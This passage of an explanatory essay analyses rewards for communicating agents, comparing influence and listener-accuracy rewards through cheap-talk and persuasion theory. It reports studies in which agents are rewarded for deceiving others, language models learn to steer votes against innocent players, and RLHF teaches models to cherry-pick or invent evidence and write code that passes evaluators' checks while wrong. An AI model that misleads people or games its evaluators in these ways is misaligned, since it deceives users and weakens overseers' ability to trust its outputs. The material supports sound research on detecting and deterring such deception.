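So even when the averages are equal, the two rewards don't give the speaker equal reason to be accurate. Under the accuracy reward, it earns 3.17 bits more for the right word than for the wrong one. Under the influence reward, it earns 0.53 bits for either. If it raised its reliability from 90% to 95%, its influence would rise to 0.71 bits, but only after the listener noticed, and a speaker that learns message by message gets no credit for that increase. Calvano and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their own learning speaker, which ignores how changing its messages in one state affects what it earns in others. This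 may partly explain why the influence reward didn't help agents learning to add digits.

### Testing the argument that influence must be useful

Jaques and colleagues hypothesise that a speaker can gain influence through messages only by being useful, because the listener is free to ignore it and learns to act from its own task reward alone. Shah and colleagues emphasise that agents earn the reward for influence whether or not the influence benefits them or their targets. The two descriptions are compatible. The reward itself does not favour useful messages, so the argument of Jaques and colleagues depends entirely on the listener.

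Part of it can be proved. Let $a_0$ be the listener's best action when it hears nothing, and let $u(a,s)$ be its reward for action $a$ in state $s$. After each message, a listener that knows the speaker's habits can pick the best action given that message, and $a_0$ is still available to it. Therefore

$$\sum_m p(m)\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid m]\;\ge\;\sum_m p(m)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a_0,s)\mid m]=\mathbb{E}[u(a_0,s)].$$

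On average, such a listener never loses by having the channel, and it gains if some message makes it strictly prefer a different action. The proof assumes that the listener knows the speaker's current habits, cares only about its task reward, and makes a decision that doesn't affect anyone else's.

A network has to learn to ignore a message. In Jaques and colleagues' agents, the symbols from other agents enter the same recurrent layer as everything else the agent perceives, and an untrained layer reacts to them arbitrarily. The listener stops reacting only after it learns from its reward that reacting doesn't help.

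Being free to ignore a message also protects a listener less when others hear the same message. Suppose a speaker tells two agents about a patch that yields two apples today, or ten next week if they leave it alone. Each agent does better by picking now, because the other one will. They get one apple each, and both would have been better off if neither had heard. Harvest has a similar structure, but agents with the influence reward did better there than the standard learner, so this is a gap in the argument and not an effect that Jaques and colleagues observed.

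The assumption that the listener learns only from its task reward fails when designers add a listening loss. In the left/right game with a random speaker, the listener is right half the time whatever it does. With a listening loss of any positive weight, it does best by always following the speaker's word or always reversing it. The speaker then earns the maximum influence reward of 1 bit per message. Both agents score perfectly on their auxiliary objectives even though no information passes between them.

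If one state is more common, following a random speaker lowers the listener's task reward, so whether the listener does it depends on the weight of the loss. In the A/B game where state A has a 70% chance, the reward drops by 0.2, so the listener follows the random speaker if the weight is above 0.2. The weight of 0.01 that Eccles and colleagues chose for the digit task would be harmless here, but 0.3, the largest they tried, would teach the listener to follow a random speaker.

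Jaques and colleagues gave no reward for being influenced in their experiment with messages, but the listener's training was not entirely separate from the influence reward. Each agent's message and action outputs shared layers, so training the messages on influence also changed layers the agent used to choose its actions. In the best settings, the message loss had a weight of less than 0.08, but the influence reward inside it had a weight of 2.8 in Cleanup and 4.8 in Harvest. I can't tell from these weights whether the effect on the shared layers was negligible.

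### What happens while the listener is still learning

Repeated contact is supposed to discourage lying, because a liar loses influence over time. Suppose the listener's 90% trust comes from a record of nine true statements in ten, and the listener adds each new result to the record. After eight lies in a row the record is nine in eighteen, and the liar has no influence left. The eight lies brought it a total of 1.25 bits of influence reward, compared with 4.90 bits for a truthful speaker's first eight messages. An accuracy reward for the same lies would have totaled −6.6 bits.

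This gives Jaques and colleagues only limited support. If the listener's trust came from ninety true statements in a hundred, it would take eighty lies to wear it down, and the liar would earn about 10 bits. A liar that keeps lying also regains its influence. With the shorter record, the listener's trust falls to 10% after eighty lies. The listener then takes each statement to mean the opposite, and the influence reward returns to its starting value of 0.53 bits. The speaker loses influence for being unpredictable. Once the listener has caught up, a speaker that is right 95% of the time and one that is wrong 95% of the time both earn 0.71 bits.

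Economists measure how well a listener learns by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by following the best fixed rule for responding to each message. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over many rounds. Ignoring the speaker is one of the fixed rules, so in the long run such a listener can't do noticeably worse than one with no channel. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) notes that some algorithms have average regret after $T$ rounds of at most a constant times $\sqrt{|A||S|/T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of messages. With two of each, the square root is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. With more messages, the bound takes longer to shrink, so the listener may spend more rounds responding to uninformative messages.

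This guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the speaker's habits change. Suppose the speaker tells the truth for 1,000 rounds and then lies for 1,000, and the listener goes to the side the speaker names as long as the speaker has been right more often than wrong so far. The listener follows the speaker in all 2,000 rounds and is right in 1,000 of them. It has no regret, because always following the speaker, always doing the opposite, and always ignoring the speaker would each have done about as well. The speaker had the full 1 bit of influence in every round but did not make the listener more accurate overall.

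Lin and Chen prove that a speaker can profit from changing its code in this way. If the speaker's habits are fixed, a no-regret listener ends up responding almost as well as if it knew them. But some no-regret listeners are "mean-based" learners, which choose whatever has worked best on average so far. A speaker that keeps changing its code can do significantly better against them than against a listener that always knows its current code. A stricter kind of learner also checks, for each of its own habits, such as going left on hearing X, whether a different action would have been better on those occasions. The speaker can gain almost nothing by changing its code against this kind of learner. The result assumes that the listener has no private information. The networks in Cleanup and Harvest have neither the no-regret guarantee nor the stricter one.

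In Calvano and colleagues' model, the listener learns at the opposite extreme and always knows the speaker's current code. When the speaker wants the listener to guess too high, it keeps inflating its messages, and the code never settles. The messages stay highly informative, though, because the listener corrects for each round of inflation. This result depends on the listener learning faster than the speaker, so it isn't guaranteed for agents that train together at similar speeds.

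Repeated contact also helps only if the listener finds out how things went. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, distinguish a listener that sees the true state after every round from one that sees only its own reward, and either can learn. A listener that sees neither may still not know whether to trust the speaker after many rounds. A speaker can also have many interactions without meeting any one listener repeatedly. Calvano and colleagues use the example of a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts, where a single host is unlikely to teach the algorithm anything. If each new listener arrives with 90% trust and leaves after one message, the speaker in effect always faces the fixed listener. The liar then earns 0.53 bits of influence every time, and each listener loses 2.32 bits of accuracy.

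### Better informed on average, and still steered

Suppose that every premise holds, and the listener reads the speaker correctly, wants only its own reward and has had plenty of time to learn. Chen and Lin retell a standard example of what a speaker can still do. A judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor knows who is guilty and wants as many convictions as possible. If the prosecutor calls every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones "guilty", a judge who hears "guilty" should put the probability of guilt at 50%. The judge is then indifferent between the verdicts and, by assumption, convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, twice the share of guilty defendants.

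The judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. As Lin and Chen explain, a correct reader's beliefs must average out to its starting belief. Here the judge sees a 50% chance of guilt in six trials out of ten and a 0% chance in the other four, which averages to the starting 30%. So the prosecutor can't raise the judge's average suspicion. It can only distribute that suspicion so that more defendants reach the point where the judge convicts.

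By the identity above, the judge's beliefs still become more accurate on average, by 0.28 bits per trial. But in three trials out of ten, the prosecutor calls an innocent person guilty, and the judge's belief in that person's innocence falls from 70% to 50%. A speaker can therefore inform a listener on average while misleading them about particular people, and can choose which people.

The prosecutor can do this without saying anything false. Suppose there is a witness against every guilty defendant and against three in seven innocent ones, and every innocent defendant has an alibi. If the prosecutor always mentions the witness when there is one and never mentions the alibi, the judge ends up with the same beliefs as in the earlier example.

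The table adds two other codes and the influence reward for each, again by my own arithmetic.

| Innocent defendants called guilty | Belief in guilt after "guilty" | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Average gain in accuracy (bits) | Influence on the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two in seven | 60% | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Three in seven | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.97 |

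Full honesty has the lowest influence of the three. A speaker with no interest in convictions, rewarded only for influence, would do best to call two in seven innocent people guilty, because the judge then convicts and acquits equally often. The reward for each message also pushes an honest speaker toward this policy. When the speaker is honest, convictions are rarer than acquittals, so "guilty" earns 1.74 bits and "innocent" earns 0.51. The speaker therefore earns more by calling an innocent defendant guilty, until the two verdicts are equally common. The judge is still right more often than with no messages, when it would acquit everybody and be right 70% of the time. Jaques and colleagues' conclusion holds in that the messages are useful, but the speaker earns more by making them less useful than they could be.

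A slightly less careful judge would not change these figures much. Chen and Lin bound how much the speaker's best result can change if the listener sometimes accepts an action slightly worse than its best one. If the judge accepts up to 0.03 less than the best expected reward, the prosecutor's best conviction rate stays between 50% and 70%. The prosecutor only has to be a little more honest, so that "guilty" leaves the judge somewhat more than 50% sure of guilt. If the prosecutor says "guilty" for two of every seven innocent defendants, the judge expects to be right 60% of the time by convicting and 40% by acquitting, so a small error wouldn't change its verdict.

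### Commands and announced plans

The prosecutor's "guilty" works as a recommendation to convict. Designers can turn any code into a set of commands by merging all the messages that lead a predictable listener to the same action, and the listener will behave as before. Chen and Lin use this step in their proofs. But merging can throw away information. Suppose the speaker in the left/right game is certain of the side half the time and 70% sure the rest of the time. If it names the likelier side and says how sure it is, each message carries 0.56 bits on average. If it only says "go left" or "go right", each message carries 0.39 bits on average. In both cases, a listener that always picks the likelier side is right 85% of the time and the influence reward is 1 bit.

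A listener has reason to follow a command only if obeying is at least as good for it as any other action, given the circumstances in which the speaker issues that command. Economists call this an obedience constraint. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if the speaker has exactly one message per action, a listener that is still learning can only follow the suggestion completely or ignore it completely, and it will ignore a speaker that doesn't meet the constraint consistently. That can leave both agents babbling. The paper's remedy is to let the speaker describe the state and leave the decision to the listener, which is then more likely to find some use for the messages. The paper extends the obedience constraint to messages of this kind and proves that the best achievable result is the same. This is a practical reason to reward information over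 obedience during training, even where commands would eventually work as well.

Some messages are useful without carrying information about the outside world. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor. The speaker tosses a coin to choose a side, says "I'll pass on the left" or "I'll pass on the right", and passes on that side. The listener moves to the other side. Without messages they would collide half the time. The influence reward and the listening measure are both at their maximum of 1, and the listener is better off. But the message carries no information about the surroundings, so an accuracy reward that scores only the listener's beliefs about them would give the speaker nothing.

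A shared random signal can help agents coordinate even if it carries no information about their plans. For example, two agents that want to meet, and don't mind where, could both go to the place indicated by a randomly chosen word. Lowe and colleagues considered whether their agents were using messages in this way, and ruled it out because the messages matched the senders' later actions much better than random ones would.

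In the corridor, designers could fix the accuracy reward by also scoring the listener's belief about what the speaker will do next. This gives the speaker a new way to collect reward, because it can make announcements about its own actions come true, unlike announcements about the outside world. It could announce at random that it will turn around or stay put, then do what it said, and earn 1 bit each time for making the listener accurate about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

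Jaques and colleagues concluded from their speakers' consistent use of symbols in Cleanup and Harvest that these speakers announced what they were doing and gained influence when that became relevant to a listener. An agent that announces it is cleaning the river may be telling the others only about itself, whereas an agent that sets off for an apple may reveal that there is an apple. Causal influence can be high for messages that share an observation, reveal the speaker's past actions or are meant to get another agent to do something. Lowe and colleagues recommend that researchers develop a separate measure for each.

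## How large must the reward be when the speaker gains from misleading the listener?

The prosecutor could raise the conviction rate only by keeping to a fixed mix of true and false accusations, in proportions the judge knew. If it instead decides what to say in each trial, the judge has no reason to listen. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, so if saying "guilty" ever led to one, it would say "guilty" about every defendant. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker can convey when it can't commit to a code and its messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

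Researchers usually simulate a version in which the state is a point between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely. The listener wants its guess to match the state, while the speaker wants the guess to exceed the state by a fixed amount $b$, the bias. Exact reports can't last, because if the listener believed every number, the speaker would report the state plus $b$. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval the state is in.

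With a bias of 0.1, for example, the speaker can say "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The listener then guesses the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker that sees exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. Below 0.3 it prefers "low", and above 0.3 it prefers "high", so neither agent gains by changing its behaviour. For a bias of $b$, the cutoff is $\tfrac12-2b$. At a bias of 0.2 it falls to 0.1, so "high" covers nine-tenths of the line, and at 0.25 it reaches 0, which leaves only one word in use.

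Sobel and Crawford prove that the listener does better as the two agents' preferences become more similar, provided they use the equilibrium with the most intervals. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything if the agents' interests are the same, but if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both agents the same payoff as babbling.

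### What self-interested learners do with a free channel

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given its own values for the items but not the other agent's. They took turns proposing a split, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In some conditions the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding on the proposer, while in others they could exchange only non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols.

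Agents that cared only about their own reward learned to compromise when they could see the proposals. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent took everything, with the winner varying at random. They earned 75% of the largest possible joint reward, compared with 77% with no channel. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards earned 99% with symbols and 95% without. Lazaridou and Baroni list a similar failure for messages that don't directly affect rewards in games where individual and group interests conflict.

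Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar. Later work suggests that this isn't the whole reason. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) put two simple learners without memory into a version of the interval game with six possible states. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

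Most runs settled in an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium in this version is babbling, where messages carry no information. Below 0.1, a perfect code is an equilibrium, but the agents used it only when the bias was close to zero, so even a small conflict of interest reduced the information they shared by more than the theory requires.

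In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) also found that standard learning algorithms can produce communication between agents that partly compete, and that the amount of communication is proportional to how much their interests align. The negotiation game may have been harder to learn because it had strings of symbols, three kinds of item and several rounds. An agent that reveals what it values also gives its partner information to exploit.

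Calvano and colleagues describe a speaker whose code keeps changing and a listener that always keeps up. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker used one or more fixed messages for the highest states and kept changing its code only below them, and both agents earned more than they would in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues expect a slower listener to do worse, because the speaker would be exaggerating to correct for a reaction that had already changed, and communication could collapse into babbling.

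### The weight that deters a lie

An accuracy reward gives the speaker a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on shared interests. The thresholds in this part and the next are my own arithmetic, not published results. In the left/right example, let $G$ be the extra task reward the speaker gets on average for naming the wrong side instead of the true one. Let $q$ be the probability the listener gives to the side the speaker names, and $w$ the weight of the accuracy reward. The true word moves the listener's belief in the true side to $q$, and the false word moves it to $1-q$. The listener's starting belief is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and honesty pays when

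$$w\,\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}\;\ge\;G.$$

The table gives the smallest weight that works in two cases. In the middle column, a lie is worth 1 however much the listener trusts the speaker. This is roughly what happens when the listener always goes to the side it thinks more likely. In the last column, the listener goes to each side with the probability it assigns to that side, and the speaker earns 1 whenever the listener ends up on the wrong side.

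| Listener's trust $q$ | Accuracy reward for truth minus reward for a lie (bits) | Weight needed if a lie is always worth 1 | Weight needed if the speaker earns 1 when the listener goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 1.71 | 0.34 |
| 51% | 0.06 | 17.3 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0 | No weight works | Nothing to gain from lying |

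At 50% trust, the listener's belief is the same whichever word it hears, so both words earn an accuracy reward of zero. An accuracy reward therefore can't start communication with a listener that ignores the words. Designers need another way to start it, such as the positive listening loss or a listener that already understands the language.

When a lie is always worth 1, deterrence can also stop working after a single lie. Suppose the weight is 0.4, which is enough at 90% trust, and the listener's trust comes from a record of nine true statements in ten. The speaker, still exploring, happens to lie once. The listener's trust drops to nine in eleven, or 82%, where the weight needed is 0.46. Lying now earns the speaker more than telling the truth, and each further lie lowers the listener's trust and reduces the penalty for the next one. In the last column this can't happen, because a lie to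 a sceptical listener is also worth less, and a weight of 0.35 is enough at every level of trust.

The accuracy reward needs a larger weight when the speaker is unsure of the truth. If the speaker is 70% sure of left and the listener puts 90% on whichever side it names, naming the likelier side earns only $0.4\times3.17=1.27$ bits more on average than naming the other. To outweigh a fixed gain of 1 from naming the less likely side, the weight has to be at least 0.79.

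The same approach works in the interval game if designers measure accuracy by squared error. The speaker's task reward there is $-(y-x-b)^2$ for a guess $y$ in state $x$. Adding $-w(y-x)^2$ gives a speaker whose ideal guess is

$$x+\frac{b}{1+w},$$

so the reward acts like a smaller bias. With $w=1$, a bias of 0.2 becomes 0.1. The cutoff between "low" and "high" moves from 0.1 to 0.3, and the listener's average squared error in that equilibrium halves, from 0.061 to 0.031. If the state can be any point on the line, no finite weight removes the bias completely. If there are only a few possible states, a small enough bias no longer matters, because the next state up is too far away to be worth claiming. In Condorelli and Furlan's version, with states 0.2 apart, a perfect code is an equilibrium once the effective bias is below 0.1, so a bias of 0.3 would need a weight of just over 2. Their learners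 used the perfect code only at biases near zero, though, so in practice the weight would probably have to be a good deal larger.

Designers could instead give the speaker a flat penalty for each false statement. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. A flat penalty larger than $G$ deters lies at any level of trust, even 50%, because it doesn't depend on the listener. But it requires words with settled meanings and a way to check each statement, and it doesn't punish a speaker for misleading by omission. An accuracy reward does penalize a true but misleading message if the message moves the listener away from the truth.

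Calvano and colleagues found that their speaker learned to use the natural vocabulary both when it faced a small penalty for departing from a message's natural meaning and when some listeners took every message at face value.

### What an influence reward can deter

With an influence reward of weight $\beta$ instead, the speaker earns $0.53\beta$ for either word when the listener has 90% trust and acts in proportion to its beliefs. The influence reward therefore cancels out in a single encounter, and the speaker is better off lying for any positive $G$, however large $\beta$ is.

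A repeated encounter can give the speaker a reason to be honest, but the reason comes from what the listener does after a lie. Suppose the listener finds out after every round whether the speaker lied, and stops listening for good after the first lie. The speaker then loses all future influence, and it can't gain from lying again. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value of a reward next round as a fraction of the same reward now. Honesty pays when the future influence is worth more than the one lie:

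$$\beta\times0.53\times\frac{d}{1-d}\;\ge\;G.$$

With $G=1$ and $d=0.9$, the weight has to be at least 0.21, which is less than the accuracy reward needs at the same level of trust. The comparison flatters the influence reward, because each assumption matters a great deal:

- With $d=0.5$, the weight rises to 1.9.
- If the listener catches only half of all lies, the weight doubles to 0.42. If it catches one in ten, the weight is 2.1.
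- If the listener forgives the speaker after five rounds, the weight is 0.51.
- If somebody else pays the speaker for each lie whether or not anyone believes it, the speaker can go on collecting after the listener has left, and the weight is again 2.1.

The calculation also assumes that the listener stops listening to a liar. If the listener reversed the liar's words instead, the liar would regain its influence. Jaques and colleagues' argument about repeated contact therefore works only if the listener detects lies quickly and then ignores the speaker. The accuracy reward does not depend on either condition, because the training program has access to the true state and can penalize the first lie immediately.

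### Rewarding agents for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded agents for making others less accurate, the opposite of an accuracy reward. Their game, *Rescue the General*, resembles party games such as Werewolf, in which players have to work out who is on which side. In the main scenario, four blue players know the direction of a general and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player has to find the general and shoot him. One green player earns points for harvesting trees and is unaffected by what happens to the general. Blue and green players can't see anyone else's team, but the red player can see the team of any player in view. There is no message channel, so players reveal themselves only by where they move and whom they shoot.

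The researchers called their reward Bayesian belief manipulation. It starts from the factor by which an observer would raise or lower its belief in the agent's true role after seeing the agent take action $a$:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_*(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}.$$

Here $\pi_z(a\mid h)$ is the probability that a player in role $z$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, $\pi_*$ is that probability for the agent's true role, and $P(z)$ is the observer's current belief that the agent's role is $z$. The agent earns a bonus of $-\log\rho$. Since $\log\rho$ is the increase in the observer's log score, the bonus is the negative of the listener-accuracy reward.

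Suppose a blue observer gives another player a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. The other player is red and walks up to a tree. If red and blue players would each do this 5% of the time and green players 50%, the observer's belief in red drops from 20% to 7%, and the red player earns 1.5 bits. If the red player instead fires a shot that red players would take 50% of the time and the others 10%, the belief rises from 20% to 56%, and the red player loses 1.5 bits.

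The agent can't read the observer's beliefs, so it has to estimate them. Each agent has a second network that predicts what the others expect it to do in each role, and which role they think it has. Training corrects these predictions against the other agents' actual outputs. So an agent loses nothing for acting suspiciously when it predicts that nobody could interpret the action that way. It also gains little by trying to deceive a player that already knows its role.

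Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red players and four without it. The bonus made up about a quarter of the red players' reward. They compared the groups by having agents from all eight play against each other.

| | Red trained without the bonus | Red trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
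| Red's average score at the end of training | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

A blue player that ignored everything it saw and guessed from the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659. The researchers conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had watched nothing. You would expect this from the reward, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the two ranges for blue overlap and 0.659 lies within the range for blue facing deceptive opponents.

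The effect on play was small. Red scores 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out. If no game ran out of time, the scores would mean red won about 14% of games with the bonus and 6% without it. The improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well as before.

One reason may be that the researchers measured blue's beliefs with a role-prediction network that is separate from the one that chooses actions and is discarded after training. Lowering that network's accuracy doesn't necessarily change what blue does. A prediction head that shares layers with the policy, or a listener that acts on its stated beliefs, would give a stronger test of whether the bonus misleads anyone.

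Without the bonus, red players did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful to red than they had expected or too hard to learn from the game reward. Green players did learn to hide their role, even without a bonus for doing so. The researchers suspect that red had started to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. Blue players learned to act openly because they needed their teammates to recognise them.

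The researchers ask whether an honesty bonus, an accuracy reward for actions much like the one that helped Tian and colleagues' bridge partners, would help blue cooperate. They also ask what would happen if the agents could talk, as language models trained to sway votes can.

### Defences on the listener's side

A listener can also protect itself without any change to the speaker's reward, most simply by learning from its own results. Condorelli and Furlan's listener did this, and at most levels of bias it learned the best response to the speaker it faced. A listening loss works against this kind of learning, so Eccles and colleagues' warning that such a loss can make an agent easier to exploit applies here.

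But learning from results is slow, and a clever opponent can adapt faster. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) consider a victim that can't represent what the deceiver is doing. Agents in their framework differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. An agent can only model opponents with fewer layers than its own, so a deceiver with one more layer can choose actions that lead the victim to the wrong conclusion. More careful reasoning doesn't help the victim, because the true explanation isn't among those it can consider.

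Under their defence, the victim keeps comparing the opponent's behaviour with its model's predictions, and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the model is wrong. It then stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game even when it loses by doing so. The opponent loses too, which makes quitting a credible threat. Alon and colleagues tested this in two repeated games. In one, a sender offers to split some money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The other is a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the payoffs. They report fairer outcomes and less exploitation by the more sophisticated agents.

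The left/right listener could use a similar rule. If it believes that the speaker tells the truth 90% of the time, it should see four or more false statements in ten only 1.3% of the time, so it could stop listening when that happens. This would supply the punishment that the influence reward needs to keep a speaker honest. But a speaker that knows the rule can lie three times in every ten without triggering it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deceiver with more layers can also manipulate the defence, though with less freedom. A stricter rule would catch more liars but also drop more honest speakers. If the listener stopped listening after three false statements in ten, it would abandon a speaker that really was 90% reliable in 7% of such runs. Alon and colleagues see the same danger in people, who may become so sensitive to anomalies that they suspect deception everywhere.

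The victim in this framework doesn't need examples of lies, because it reasons from a model of its opponent and its alarm compares behaviour with that model. Alon and colleagues note that intrusion detection systems often need labelled examples, and that an attacker who knows this can learn to avoid detection. They also cite work on communicating agents in which deceivers did well against listeners that always played the same way or had predictable learning biases.

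## What happens when language models are trained to sway their listeners?

A company that trains a language model to sell wants listeners to move in one direction, towards buying. Campaigns want votes, and developers often train models to win people's approval for their answers. Each of these is an influence reward with a goal attached. If $g$ is what the designer wants the listener to believe, a simple persuasion reward is

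$$r=\log_2\frac{b_1(g)}{b_0(g)}.$$

Replacing $g$ with the true state would turn this into the listener-accuracy reward, but a seller's goal is the same whether or not the product is good.

Suppose the speaker in the left/right example is rewarded for convincing the listener of left. If the listener is fixed and trusts the speaker at 90%, a speaker that always says "left" earns 0.85 bits per message. An accuracy reward for the same messages would average −0.74 bits. A listener that adapts learns that the word carries no information and stays at 50%, so the speaker earns nothing. No other code would earn more on average, because the beliefs of a listener that interprets messages correctly average out to its starting belief. The speaker can gain more from such a listener when the reward depends on the listener's decisions, like the prosecutor's reward for convictions.

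Most experiments with language models use listeners that don't learn, so a speaker that misleads them doesn't lose their trust. Human listeners can learn, and they know things the speaker didn't tell them, but a conversation of about ten minutes gives them little time to check what they hear.

### Steering votes in hidden-role games

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, released in October 2026, tests both sides of a conversation. The researchers fine-tuned five small language models (continued their training) on party games in which players have hidden roles. In most experiments, they trained one player, and frozen language models played the others.

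The researchers first rewarded the model only for winning, and the results across six games were erratic. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. The outcome of a game again provided little feedback on any single message. The researchers then rewarded two skills separately, which they call social reading and social influence.

For reading, the model saw part of a game and had to name the hidden werewolves, or each player's side in a game called Avalon. The program knew the answer, so this reward depended on the truth. For influence, there were two tasks:

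- **Vote steering.** In One Night Werewolf, players talk and then vote on whom to eliminate. The model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's team wins. It chose a player who was not the werewolf and tried to turn the others against that player. Its reward depended on how many of them voted for its target and spared the werewolf.
- **Team approval.** In Avalon, players vote on whether to send a proposed team on a mission. The other players voted once without the model's message and again after reading it. The model's reward depended on whether the second vote came out as intended and how many votes had moved that way. This is close to the comparison behind the original influence reward, with a direction added.

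The table shows how much each model improved during training. The influence figures compare the first and last 20 training steps. The study reports them as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Vote steering | Team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 19 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
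| GLM-4-9B | 11 | 21 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | No finished run | 9 | 28.7 | 16.3 |

The researchers conclude that models learn influence less reliably than reading. That fits the results for vote steering, where one model gained 14 times as much as another, better than those for team approval, where every model gained more than 10 points. When the researchers repeated two of the experiments four times, performance improved in every run, by 14.8 to 35.7 points for reading in Werewolf and by 7.0 to 26.3 points for vote steering with Qwen2.5-7B. Vote steering may be harder because the Minion has to pick a believable target as well as argue against it.

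The researchers didn't count false statements. But in vote steering the target is never the werewolf, so every vote the Minion wins is a mistake by the voter. The werewolf's team also won more often after training, by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B and by 4 to 17 points with the other models. The effect on play was larger than Aitchison and colleagues found when they rewarded agents for making others less accurate. The Minion could have won votes with lies or with true remarks chosen to mislead. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the influence of evidence from that of repetition, confidence or tricks that work only on particular models.

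The same kind of reward can also favour the truth. In a later experiment, the researchers trained all the players on the good side together and rewarded them partly for getting others to vote against a real werewolf. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. However, these players shared one network, and their opponents did not learn. The players may have learned to spot werewolves by their different writing style. The trained side also won 72% to 96% of games against nine other models, but those models would have written differently too, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation.

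Influence can also do harm when the speaker is mistaken. In an experiment without training, the researchers asked good-side players to plan how to sway the others. When Qwen3-4B planned without first writing down who it suspected, its win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When it wrote down its suspicions and then planned, it won 34% of games. The other four models gained a little from planning alone.

Raters who did not know which model they were judging scored complete games from 1 to 5. The trained model received 2.70 for influence and coordination, compared with 1.54 for the untrained one. The study describes the raters as people, but one of its checks removes games where the evaluator and an opponent came from the same model family. This suggests a language model provided some of the ratings.

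### Winning approval for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model earns a reward for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. This is a persuasion reward in which the goal is always to convince the listener that the model's answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this reward's effects, compared the same models before and after RLHF.

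In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. A pilot study showed that judges usually tried a couple of simple tests, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the judges' verdicts better than the programs' true correctness did.

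Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. For questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, judges' acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. With the first reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time overall after training, which is worse than random guessing.

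Wen and colleagues identified wrong answers by comparing the models' answers with reference answers. The comparison before and after training is good evidence that training made the judges worse at evaluating answers. Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing, but not more frequent. Judges' feedback showed that the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the judges' own tests but still contained errors. The researchers didn't report how often the models invented evidence.

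This result is now old. The models had seven billion parameters, and the judges of the text questions were already wrong more than 40% of the time before training. The result shows that an approval reward can produce this failure by accident, but not how common the failure is in current models.

### Sales, votes and clicks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 people simulated by a frozen copy of GPT-4o mini each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority chose. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

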